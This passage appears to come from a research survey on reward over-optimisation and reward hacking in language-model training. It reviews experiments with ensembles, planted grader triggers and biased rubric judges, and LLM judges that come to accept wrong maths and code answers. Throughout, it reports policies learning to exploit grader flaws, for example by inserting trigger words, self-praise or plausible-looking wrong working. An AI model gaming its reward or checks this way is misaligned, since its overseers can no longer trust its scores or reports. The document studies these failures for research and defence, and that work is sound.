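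The DPO loss depends only on how training changes the relative probabilities of the two responses in each recorded pair, so it does not determine how much probability goes to other responses. Suppose one person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody has judged a third response, $y_3$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ start out equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimises the loss, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and $y_3$ 98%. In a toy task with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that the data did not contain.

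This is over-optimisation with no separate grader to hack. It is also hard to notice from training statistics. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between win rate and either the loss or the share of preference pairs the policy ordered correctly.

### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, so that an error in one carries less weight. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some experiments they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

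Best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples showed no over-optimisation with either of the two cautious scores. The plain mean still led to a decline in quality when labels were noisy, since one large overestimate can raise the mean. Under PPO, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered quality considerably.

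Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

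Ensembles were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest of these reward models, responses selected by a single model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

Every member of the ensemble made some of the same errors, however, so combining their scores did not stop the policy from exploiting them. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data but roughly 50% of those from a policy trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the score measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

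Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a result that matches this pattern. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the quality of a policy optimised on its mean score approaches what it would be if the policy were optimised on the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. The difference shrinks with the square root of the number of members. Adding members therefore cancels the errors of individual models but doesn't remove any bias in that overall average.

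A weak KL penalty magnifies any error that remains in the reward model. Under exponential reweighting, overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight by about 2.7 when the penalty coefficient is 1, and by about 22,000 when it is 0.1.

Ensembles also take more compute to run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute needed by having three scoring layers share one language model, and reports gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. Because the three layers share their pretraining, they probably share many errors.

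### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$ and the coefficients stay the same:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The highest point of this curve is proportional to $k$, since each round would repeat the best gain of the first.

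Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found smaller returns. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold grader labelling fresh comparisons in each. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth it stayed positive, but the improvement had levelled off after three rounds, and every variant still showed some over-optimisation. These results are only loosely comparable with Gao's formula, because the best variant restarted the policy from the same point each round.

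Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest. The policy's starting point also mattered. A policy that continued from the end of the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model therefore may not repair a policy that has already over-optimised.

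Retraining may even entrench a mistake. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy produces responses that the reward model overrates, and training on those responses reinforces the error. In the paper's small simulations, this loop was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

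One correction adjusts a response's score according to how retraining the reward model on that response would change it. If the reward model overrates a response, retraining should lower the score, so the correction lowers it in advance. This calculation requires knowing the true preference. A less demanding method estimates the error from how the reward model's preferences changed between its last two versions.

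Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and had another model compare answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the version that used the true preferences beat ordinary retraining 63% of the time. The other version, the only one available in practice, won 55% of the time after leaving out 374 ties. The reported one-sided p-value for this second result is 0.029, which would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test, so the evidence for it is weak.

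Other recent methods update the reward model and the policy together throughout training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind eventually collapse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helps, but both give worse results than the paper's own algorithm. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes small, frequent updates that use information from the policy. The method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's responses into positive and negative examples, then trains the reward model on them. This may sharpen distinctions the reward model already makes, but a response it confidently overrates would count as a positive example.

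### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao's experiments left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a rule. With a KL budget $K$ and $M$ comparisons, the largest achievable gain in true quality is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

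where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality across responses. The constant $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt, and it represents how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others.

The derivation treats the qualities of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A starting policy that chooses responses independently of their quality gains nothing on average. For a policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting policy, a standard inequality caps the average gain at $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The cap is lowest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-n sampling makes this result plausible, because its KL divergence from the starting policy is about $\log n$, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average.

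The preference data impose a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about the quality of any other response, so the policy can't do better than the best of those $2pM$ draws, which is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$ above average. The lower of the two limits applies.

Aouad and colleagues show that, for large KL budgets and datasets, a policy's gain can come within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which uses all $M$ comparisons and ranks those responses completely. The policy can then pick the best relevant response that its KL budget allows.

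They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold grader of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$.

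The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test. With noisy labels, the fits in $\sqrt{\log M}$ dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and for the smallest proxy $\log M$ did slightly better. With noise-free labels, the square root fit better for the two larger proxies. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so $M$ grew only by adding prompts, and the test can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

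As a practical rule, the KL budget should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence or, in best-of-n, about ten times as many samples. Since $p$ is unknown, the rule can help adjust a budget that already works but not choose the first one. It also implies that returns from data diminish sharply, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

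Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool and did not train any policies. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently, so it may need a different KL budget. Their theory also does not explain why quality falls. Its ideal proxy is the expected quality of each response given the comparisons, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers expected quality. Expected quality can fall only if the reward model misjudges responses in a way the ideal proxy would not.

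### A gold grader is not human judgement

In all the gold-model experiments, the gold grader's mistakes count as truth. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of samples for the riddle to 30,000, the proxy picked an answer about potholes. The gold grader scored it at 0.55, above the sponge's 0.48, so the worse answer was recorded as an improvement. A gold model also can't capture the mismatch between labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues note is a further source of over-optimisation in real preference tuning. Labellers may, for instance, choose a response that only appears to do what they asked.

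The gold grader also cannot detect errors it shares with the proxy, because those errors raise both scores. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this effect by comparing a larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences as the proxies, with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with win rates that fell as the KL divergence grew. Experiments whose gold grader closely resembles the proxy are therefore likely to understate over-optimisation.

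## Experiments that plant known errors in the grader

When a policy exploits a real judge, it can be hard to tell which of the judge's errors caused the damage. To avoid this problem, researchers can start with a trusted score, such as a match with an answer key, and add an error of known form. They train the policy on the altered score and keep recording the original. Any difference between the two scores comes from the planted error, so they know what causes the hacking and can see when it begins.

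### Randomly flipped scores

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used PPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and a program scored them against an answer key. For a random share of problems, the program reversed all four scores. Before training, the model solved about 5% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. Its best result was 75.85% when trained with accurate scores and 72.02% when the scores were reversed on 40% of problems. Training failed when they were reversed on 50%, where $J$ is zero.

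Reversing a share $p$ of the scores gives $J = 1 - 2p$, so Qwen learned almost as much at $J = 0.2$ as it did with accurate scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the scores were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, which held it back even with accurate scores.

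Qwen may also have needed little information about correctness. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers, rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to", and penalized repetition. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it hit the length limit without giving a final answer.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy or even random rewards on Qwen2.5 did not carry over to the Llama or OLMo model families. Qwen may have already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that, when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A high MATH-500 score is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn from noisy rewards.

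In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used programming problems instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python tasks with three unit tests each, and reversed every test result for a random share of the groups. The model trained on accurate results scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems, averaged over two late evaluations. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, 25% lowered it by 1.4 points and 30% by 2.0. Noise of 40% or more lowered it much further.

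These results do not establish a safe level of noise. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues also added no noise to the score's penalty for responses without a code block, so the policy always had some accurate feedback.

Lv and colleagues reversed the grades for whole problems because they expected that errors on individual answers would only slow training. Plesner and colleagues found errors on individual responses more harmful than errors on whole groups of responses. Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.900 without errors. At a 10% error rate, it was 0.891 when errors affected whole groups and 0.864, based on only two runs, when they affected single responses.

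The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Reversing every grade in a group flips the sign of each advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is 80% of what it should be. Suppose instead that the grader has an independent 10% chance of misgrading each answer, and that one answer in a group of eight is correct. That answer should have an advantage of 2.65. If the grader also accepts one wrong answer, both get 1.73. Averaged over all possible errors, the correct answer's advantage is 1.86, or 70% of its proper value. When half the answers are correct, the two kinds of noise have almost the same average effect, so individual errors should matter most on very hard or very easy problems.

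The training setup also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty but omitted clipping, which limits how much each update can change the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

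An error in an answer key recurs every time the policy attempts that problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, imitated this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had given. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy averaged over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. When the models had several attempts at each problem, those trained on wrong labels did worse than before training.

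Earlier work had found that training on answers that were supposedly all incorrect caused a loss of only 5%. According to a summary of Zhu and Kang's research published by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), many of those answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper's finding that 16.4% of the labels built from a model's supposedly wrong answers were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

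With every label wrong, the checker rejects all correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, so $J$ is negative. The theory of Rad and colleagues then predicts collapse, but performance fell by only about ten points. This is likely because each wrong label rewards an answer to only one problem, so the policy learns nothing it can reuse on others. In Li and colleagues' tiny transformer, wrong answers likewise spread much less when each was rewarded on only one problem.

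### Triggers in arithmetic problems

Egashira and colleagues planted errors that a policy could reuse on every problem. Their tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose true answers a program can compute. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. The table shows pass@1 (the percentage of single attempts that were correct) on 500 new questions.

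| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

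Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

When the trigger word was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an output block containing an arbitrary number. When it was "Certainly", they opened with the word and then reasoned mostly as before.

Accuracy stalled under the "Certainly" and near-miss rules because the checker soon accepted almost everything. Under the near-miss rule, the false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50, so most groups of four had equal scores and gave no training signal. The same three outcomes (delay, plateau or collapse) appeared across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

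Narrowing an error can make it more harmful. Egashira and colleagues halved the near-miss range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one. Although the checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, the trained models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule trained the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

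False negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

### Which triggers cause a collapse

To explain why "python" was so much worse than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

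$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would have if the grader made no errors. $C(t)$ is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse.

They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in between 5% and 15% of the model's responses before training. Of the 51, 29 had a positive conditional advantage and 22 a negative one. The paper describes four of the runs in detail:

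| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Share of responses before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

A trigger with a positive conditional advantage spreads because it accompanies correct work, and accuracy stalls once the checker accepts nearly everything. The model trained with the trigger "to the result" used the phrase at each addition and still got most sums right. A trigger with a negative conditional advantage competes with correct answers and can displace them if it is common at the start. For example, the model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over. If such a trigger is rarer at the start, correct answers displace it before it does any damage.

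Egashira and colleagues treat the conditional advantage and the initial frequency as two separate factors. Gupta and Joshi summarise the loss of accuracy as following the product of the two, but the four examples do not fit this. Accuracy is 2% when the product is about −0.017, 89% at −0.008, 72% at 0.011 and 68% at 0.033. The sign of the conditional advantage determines which kind of failure is possible, and frequency matters most when the advantage is negative.

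The "python" rule had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, because it never wrote the word during training.

How reliably a trigger works also matters. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

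Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on the true verdicts, not on how often the checker accepts the trigger. A better explanation is that solving the sum eventually earned more reward than writing the trigger. This fits Qwen's recovery at 80%, since its honest attempts were mostly wrong at first and earned more reward as it learned. It does not fully explain the result at 50%, because the trigger's 50% acceptance rate was still higher than the roughly 20% success rate of an honest attempt at the start.

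### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Arithmetic has a right answer, but much of the work that judges grade does not. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for tasks of this kind. It uses two judges. One scores the response against a rubric, which gives the clean score. The other looks for a single feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on

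$$\text{proxy score} = \text{clean score} + \alpha b$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

The researchers planted four biases, one at a time:

- **Lexical:** particular words, such as "empower", or a closing phrase such as "feel free".
- **Tone:** blessings and other warm closing remarks.
- **Self-praise:** statements that the response meets the user's needs.
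- **Format:** a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

They tried each bias on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable constraints, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics. This gave eight runs.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking using two quantities, each averaged over five training steps. The first is the mean difference between the proxy and clean scores. The second is the share of high-scoring responses that contain the planted feature, according to a separate pattern-matching rule. Onset is the first step at which both reach their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with differences of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range.

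The difference between the scores is 0.5 times the share of responses that earn the bonus, so it reaches the 0.08 threshold when 16% of responses earn it. Onset defined this way shows that the planted feature has spread, but quality may not have fallen by then.

The table gives the onsets and each model's post-training score on a test of the same skill, which is IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench itself for the medical runs. The text below explains the odds ratio.

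| Dataset and bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, no bias | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, tone | No hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench, no bias | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
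| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, format | No hacking | – | – |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three hacked VerInstruct models ended below their starting score. On HealthBench, only the self-praise model did, while the other two improved slightly but less than the model trained without a bias. Because they knew when hacking began, Wang and colleagues could also test an agent that searches training logs for it.

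### Discovering a bias and exploiting it

Wang and colleagues call a bias discoverable if hacking begins early. They expected discoverability to depend on how often the biased feature accompanies good work, which they measured with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps. The ratio is the odds that a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If the feature appears in 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

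Among the six hacked runs, those with lower odds ratios tended to have later onsets. The rank correlation is −0.83, just short of conventional statistical significance with so few runs. The two self-praise runs had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets, and they account for much of the pattern.

Results with other bonus sizes weaken the case further. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0, and their figures contradict their conclusion that the relationship held throughout. At 0.3, the lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88) but a much earlier onset (step 133 against 316). At 1.0, the ratios were 0.87 against 0.95, and the onsets were step 70 against 262. A larger bonus did make hacking start earlier in both settings.

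The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the feature is. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two runs without hacking had features that were too rare, since warm closing remarks are unusual in VerInstruct and rigid formats are unusual in medical advice. They did not test whether longer training would eventually lead to hacking.

The odds ratio resembles conditional advantage, because both compare the quality of responses with and without a feature. Yet rarer triggers with a negative conditional advantage died out in the arithmetic experiments, while self-praise eventually took over on both datasets. The form of the reward may explain the difference. In the arithmetic task, a correct answer already earns the full score, so adding the trigger doesn't raise it. In CHERRL, the feature adds 0.5 to the score of any response, even a good one.

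Wang and colleagues define exploitability as how fast the feature spreads after onset. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct. To test whether the format feature was harder to produce, they asked the untrained policy for each feature directly, 300 times per bias. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for lexical features, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format.

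The size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the features spread. The format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the value of $\alpha$. On HealthBench, the lexical feature went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. This supports the idea that a policy's abilities limit how fast it can exploit a bias, but the evidence is limited to one slow-spreading pattern in a single small model.

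### Planted errors and real judges

These experiments show what happens once a grader has an exploitable error, but not how often real judges have one. The researchers chose features that were easy to detect, and in the three-word phrase experiment they chose only phrases the model already used fairly often. A real judge's worst error might be too rare for the policy to find, or it might depend on a subtle combination of features.

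Real errors are also harder to separate from quality than planted ones. A longer medical answer may be better up to a point and padded beyond it, so the grader's error isn't a separate bonus that can be subtracted. CHERRL's "clean" score leaves out the planted bonus, but the clean judge still has biases of its own, so, like a gold grader, it can score exploitation as improvement. Two of the paper's authors regraded responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a check this small could easily miss a bias that matters only in some runs.

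A real judge may have many such errors at once, and errors can interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejects English with the rule that accepts "Certainly", giving the rejection priority. Qwen again switched to Chinese, so the English trigger was of no use to it and training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error alone had made it collapse.

The choice of models also limits the evidence. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

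In a more realistic test, Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with judges that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871 on the validation problems. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the true passes, but a larger share of the smaller judge's predicted passes were wrong. The decline looks like over-optimisation, but there was only one run per judge. Because nobody planted the errors, it is also unclear which of them the policy learned to exploit.

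## Training runs checked against hidden correct answers

Experiments with planted errors show how a policy responds to a flaw that researchers chose. To test whether a policy can find flaws in an ordinary judge on its own, researchers train it against the unmodified judge and audit the results using correct answers withheld from training.

### An audit hidden from policy and judge

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B both wrote and judged the answers. Each of two rounds used 128 training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and ran at most 96 steps of DPO. The audit used the 1,319 test questions. The judge's prompt contained the question, the final answer, the working and an instruction to solve the problem independently.

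Zhou made the policy answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, to keep accuracy low and give the judge many wrong answers to accept or reject. Over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose to 94% on average, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not change significantly.

Training made the model's wrong answers easier for even an untrained judge to accept. Zhou used the same untrained judge to score answers from before and after training, because the model had judged its own answers and might have become more lenient. On 128 test questions, the untrained judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. In the same experiment, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 0.89 with a 14-billion-parameter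 model. The accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than before training, so padding does not explain the change.

In the control runs, Zhou rewarded exact matches. The gap barely moved, and accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. Even a perfectly accurate reward improved the policy very little in this set-up, so a judge had little chance of improving it.

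### The gap and its ceiling

As before, $A$ is the policy's accuracy, and $T$ and $F$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge's pass rate is $AT + (1-A)F$. Subtracting $A$ gives the score-truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1-A)F - A(1-T)$$

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the correct answers it rejects. Because $F$ cannot exceed 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap, the gap is at most $1 - A$. Over the three runs, the gap after training averaged 0.735, compared with an upper bound of 0.80.

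This bound holds by arithmetic for any judge, including one that accepts everything, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A measurement could contradict only the version that uses accuracy from before training, and only if training made the policy less accurate. The bound is still useful for showing where a large gap is possible. A policy that is right 90% of the time cannot have a gap above 0.10, however bad the judge is.

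Zhou predicts which settings are most at risk by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate before training by the policy's share of wrong answers, which gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. This risk score separates high-risk settings from low-risk ones reasonably well, but does not always separate settings of similar risk. Among four sizes of Qwen3, the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score, 0.30, but the second-largest final gap, 0.62. The 14-billion-parameter model had a higher score, 0.35, and the smallest gap, 0.53. A judge that is strict at the start may therefore offer little protection once training begins.

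### Other judges accept the same wrong answers

Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B policy's answers to four other judges not used in training. If the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge should catch the errors. The table shows one run before and after training.

| Judge | False-positive rate | Discrimination ($J$) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.31 → 0.06 |
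| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 → 0.83 | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge got worse. Llama's false-positive rate rose the least, but it also accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, which accounts for about half of its loss in discrimination.

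Requiring all three model families to agree hardly helped. After training in this run, all three accepted 55% of wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama alone. Averaged over three runs, all three accepted 65%. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three newly accepted, 117 were to questions where none of them had accepted the policy's earlier attempt.

The panel did even worse as a training signal. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. Training a Qwen policy against a single judge from another family, Llama, also left a gap of about 0.40.

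Zhou explains this with a signal that all the judges share, namely how plausible an answer looks. Let $s$ be the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges are otherwise independent, then for three judges

$$\mathbb{E}[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[q_1(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_3(s)]$$

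The left side is the false-positive rate of a panel that must be unanimous, and the right side is what that rate would be if the judges' errors were unrelated.

Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. All three accept a wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their errors were unrelated, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. If the policy learns to write only plausible wrong answers, the figure rises to 73%. A majority vote does worse, with its false-positive rate rising from 50% to 97%. Zhou proves that the same problem affects every rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Ensembles of reward models have a similar weakness when their members share errors.

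Correlation between the judges explains only part of the panel's failure. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, whereas independent errors at the same individual rates would have produced about 497 such cases. The panel failed mostly because training raised each judge's false-positive rate. Plausibility is also an inferred cause, since Zhou did not measure it separately from the judges' verdicts.

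### Selecting programs without training

Best-of-n selection produced a similar gap on programming problems, with no restriction on the policy's reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The same model judged the programs, and hidden unit tests determined which were correct. With one program per problem, the share the judge approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge chose among 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

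The lack of improvement is surprising because the judge had some ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. It accepted about 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. One likely reason is that problems differ in difficulty. If the policy cannot solve a problem, all 16 programs are wrong, and at a 45% acceptance rate the judge will almost certainly accept at least one. On an easy problem, most of the programs are already correct, so selecting among them helps little.

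The gap also depends heavily on how the judge's prompt is worded. Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 1,920 programs under a strict prompt and a lenient one. With 16 programs to choose from, its gap was −0.11 under the strict prompt, because it rejected too much, and 0.72 under the lenient one. A gap measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the judge in general.

### Runs that do and do not hack

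Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly. The false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in the three runs with reward hacking and did not rise in the others.

The hacked Gemma runs also produced longer responses, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the Qwen runs, the accepted wrong answers had become shorter, so the two policies probably found different exploits. A Qwen judge still accepted more of the wrong answers from the two hacked Gemma runs that Zhou tested it on.

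Results vary so much between runs that a single clean run is weak evidence that a judge is safe. If half of all runs lead to reward hacking, three runs will all be clean one time in eight.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge might do better if it worked out the answer before considering the policy's. Zhou first told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, but on 128 questions it still accepted 71.9% of the hacked wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted a response as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. The same rule cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate to 3.5%.

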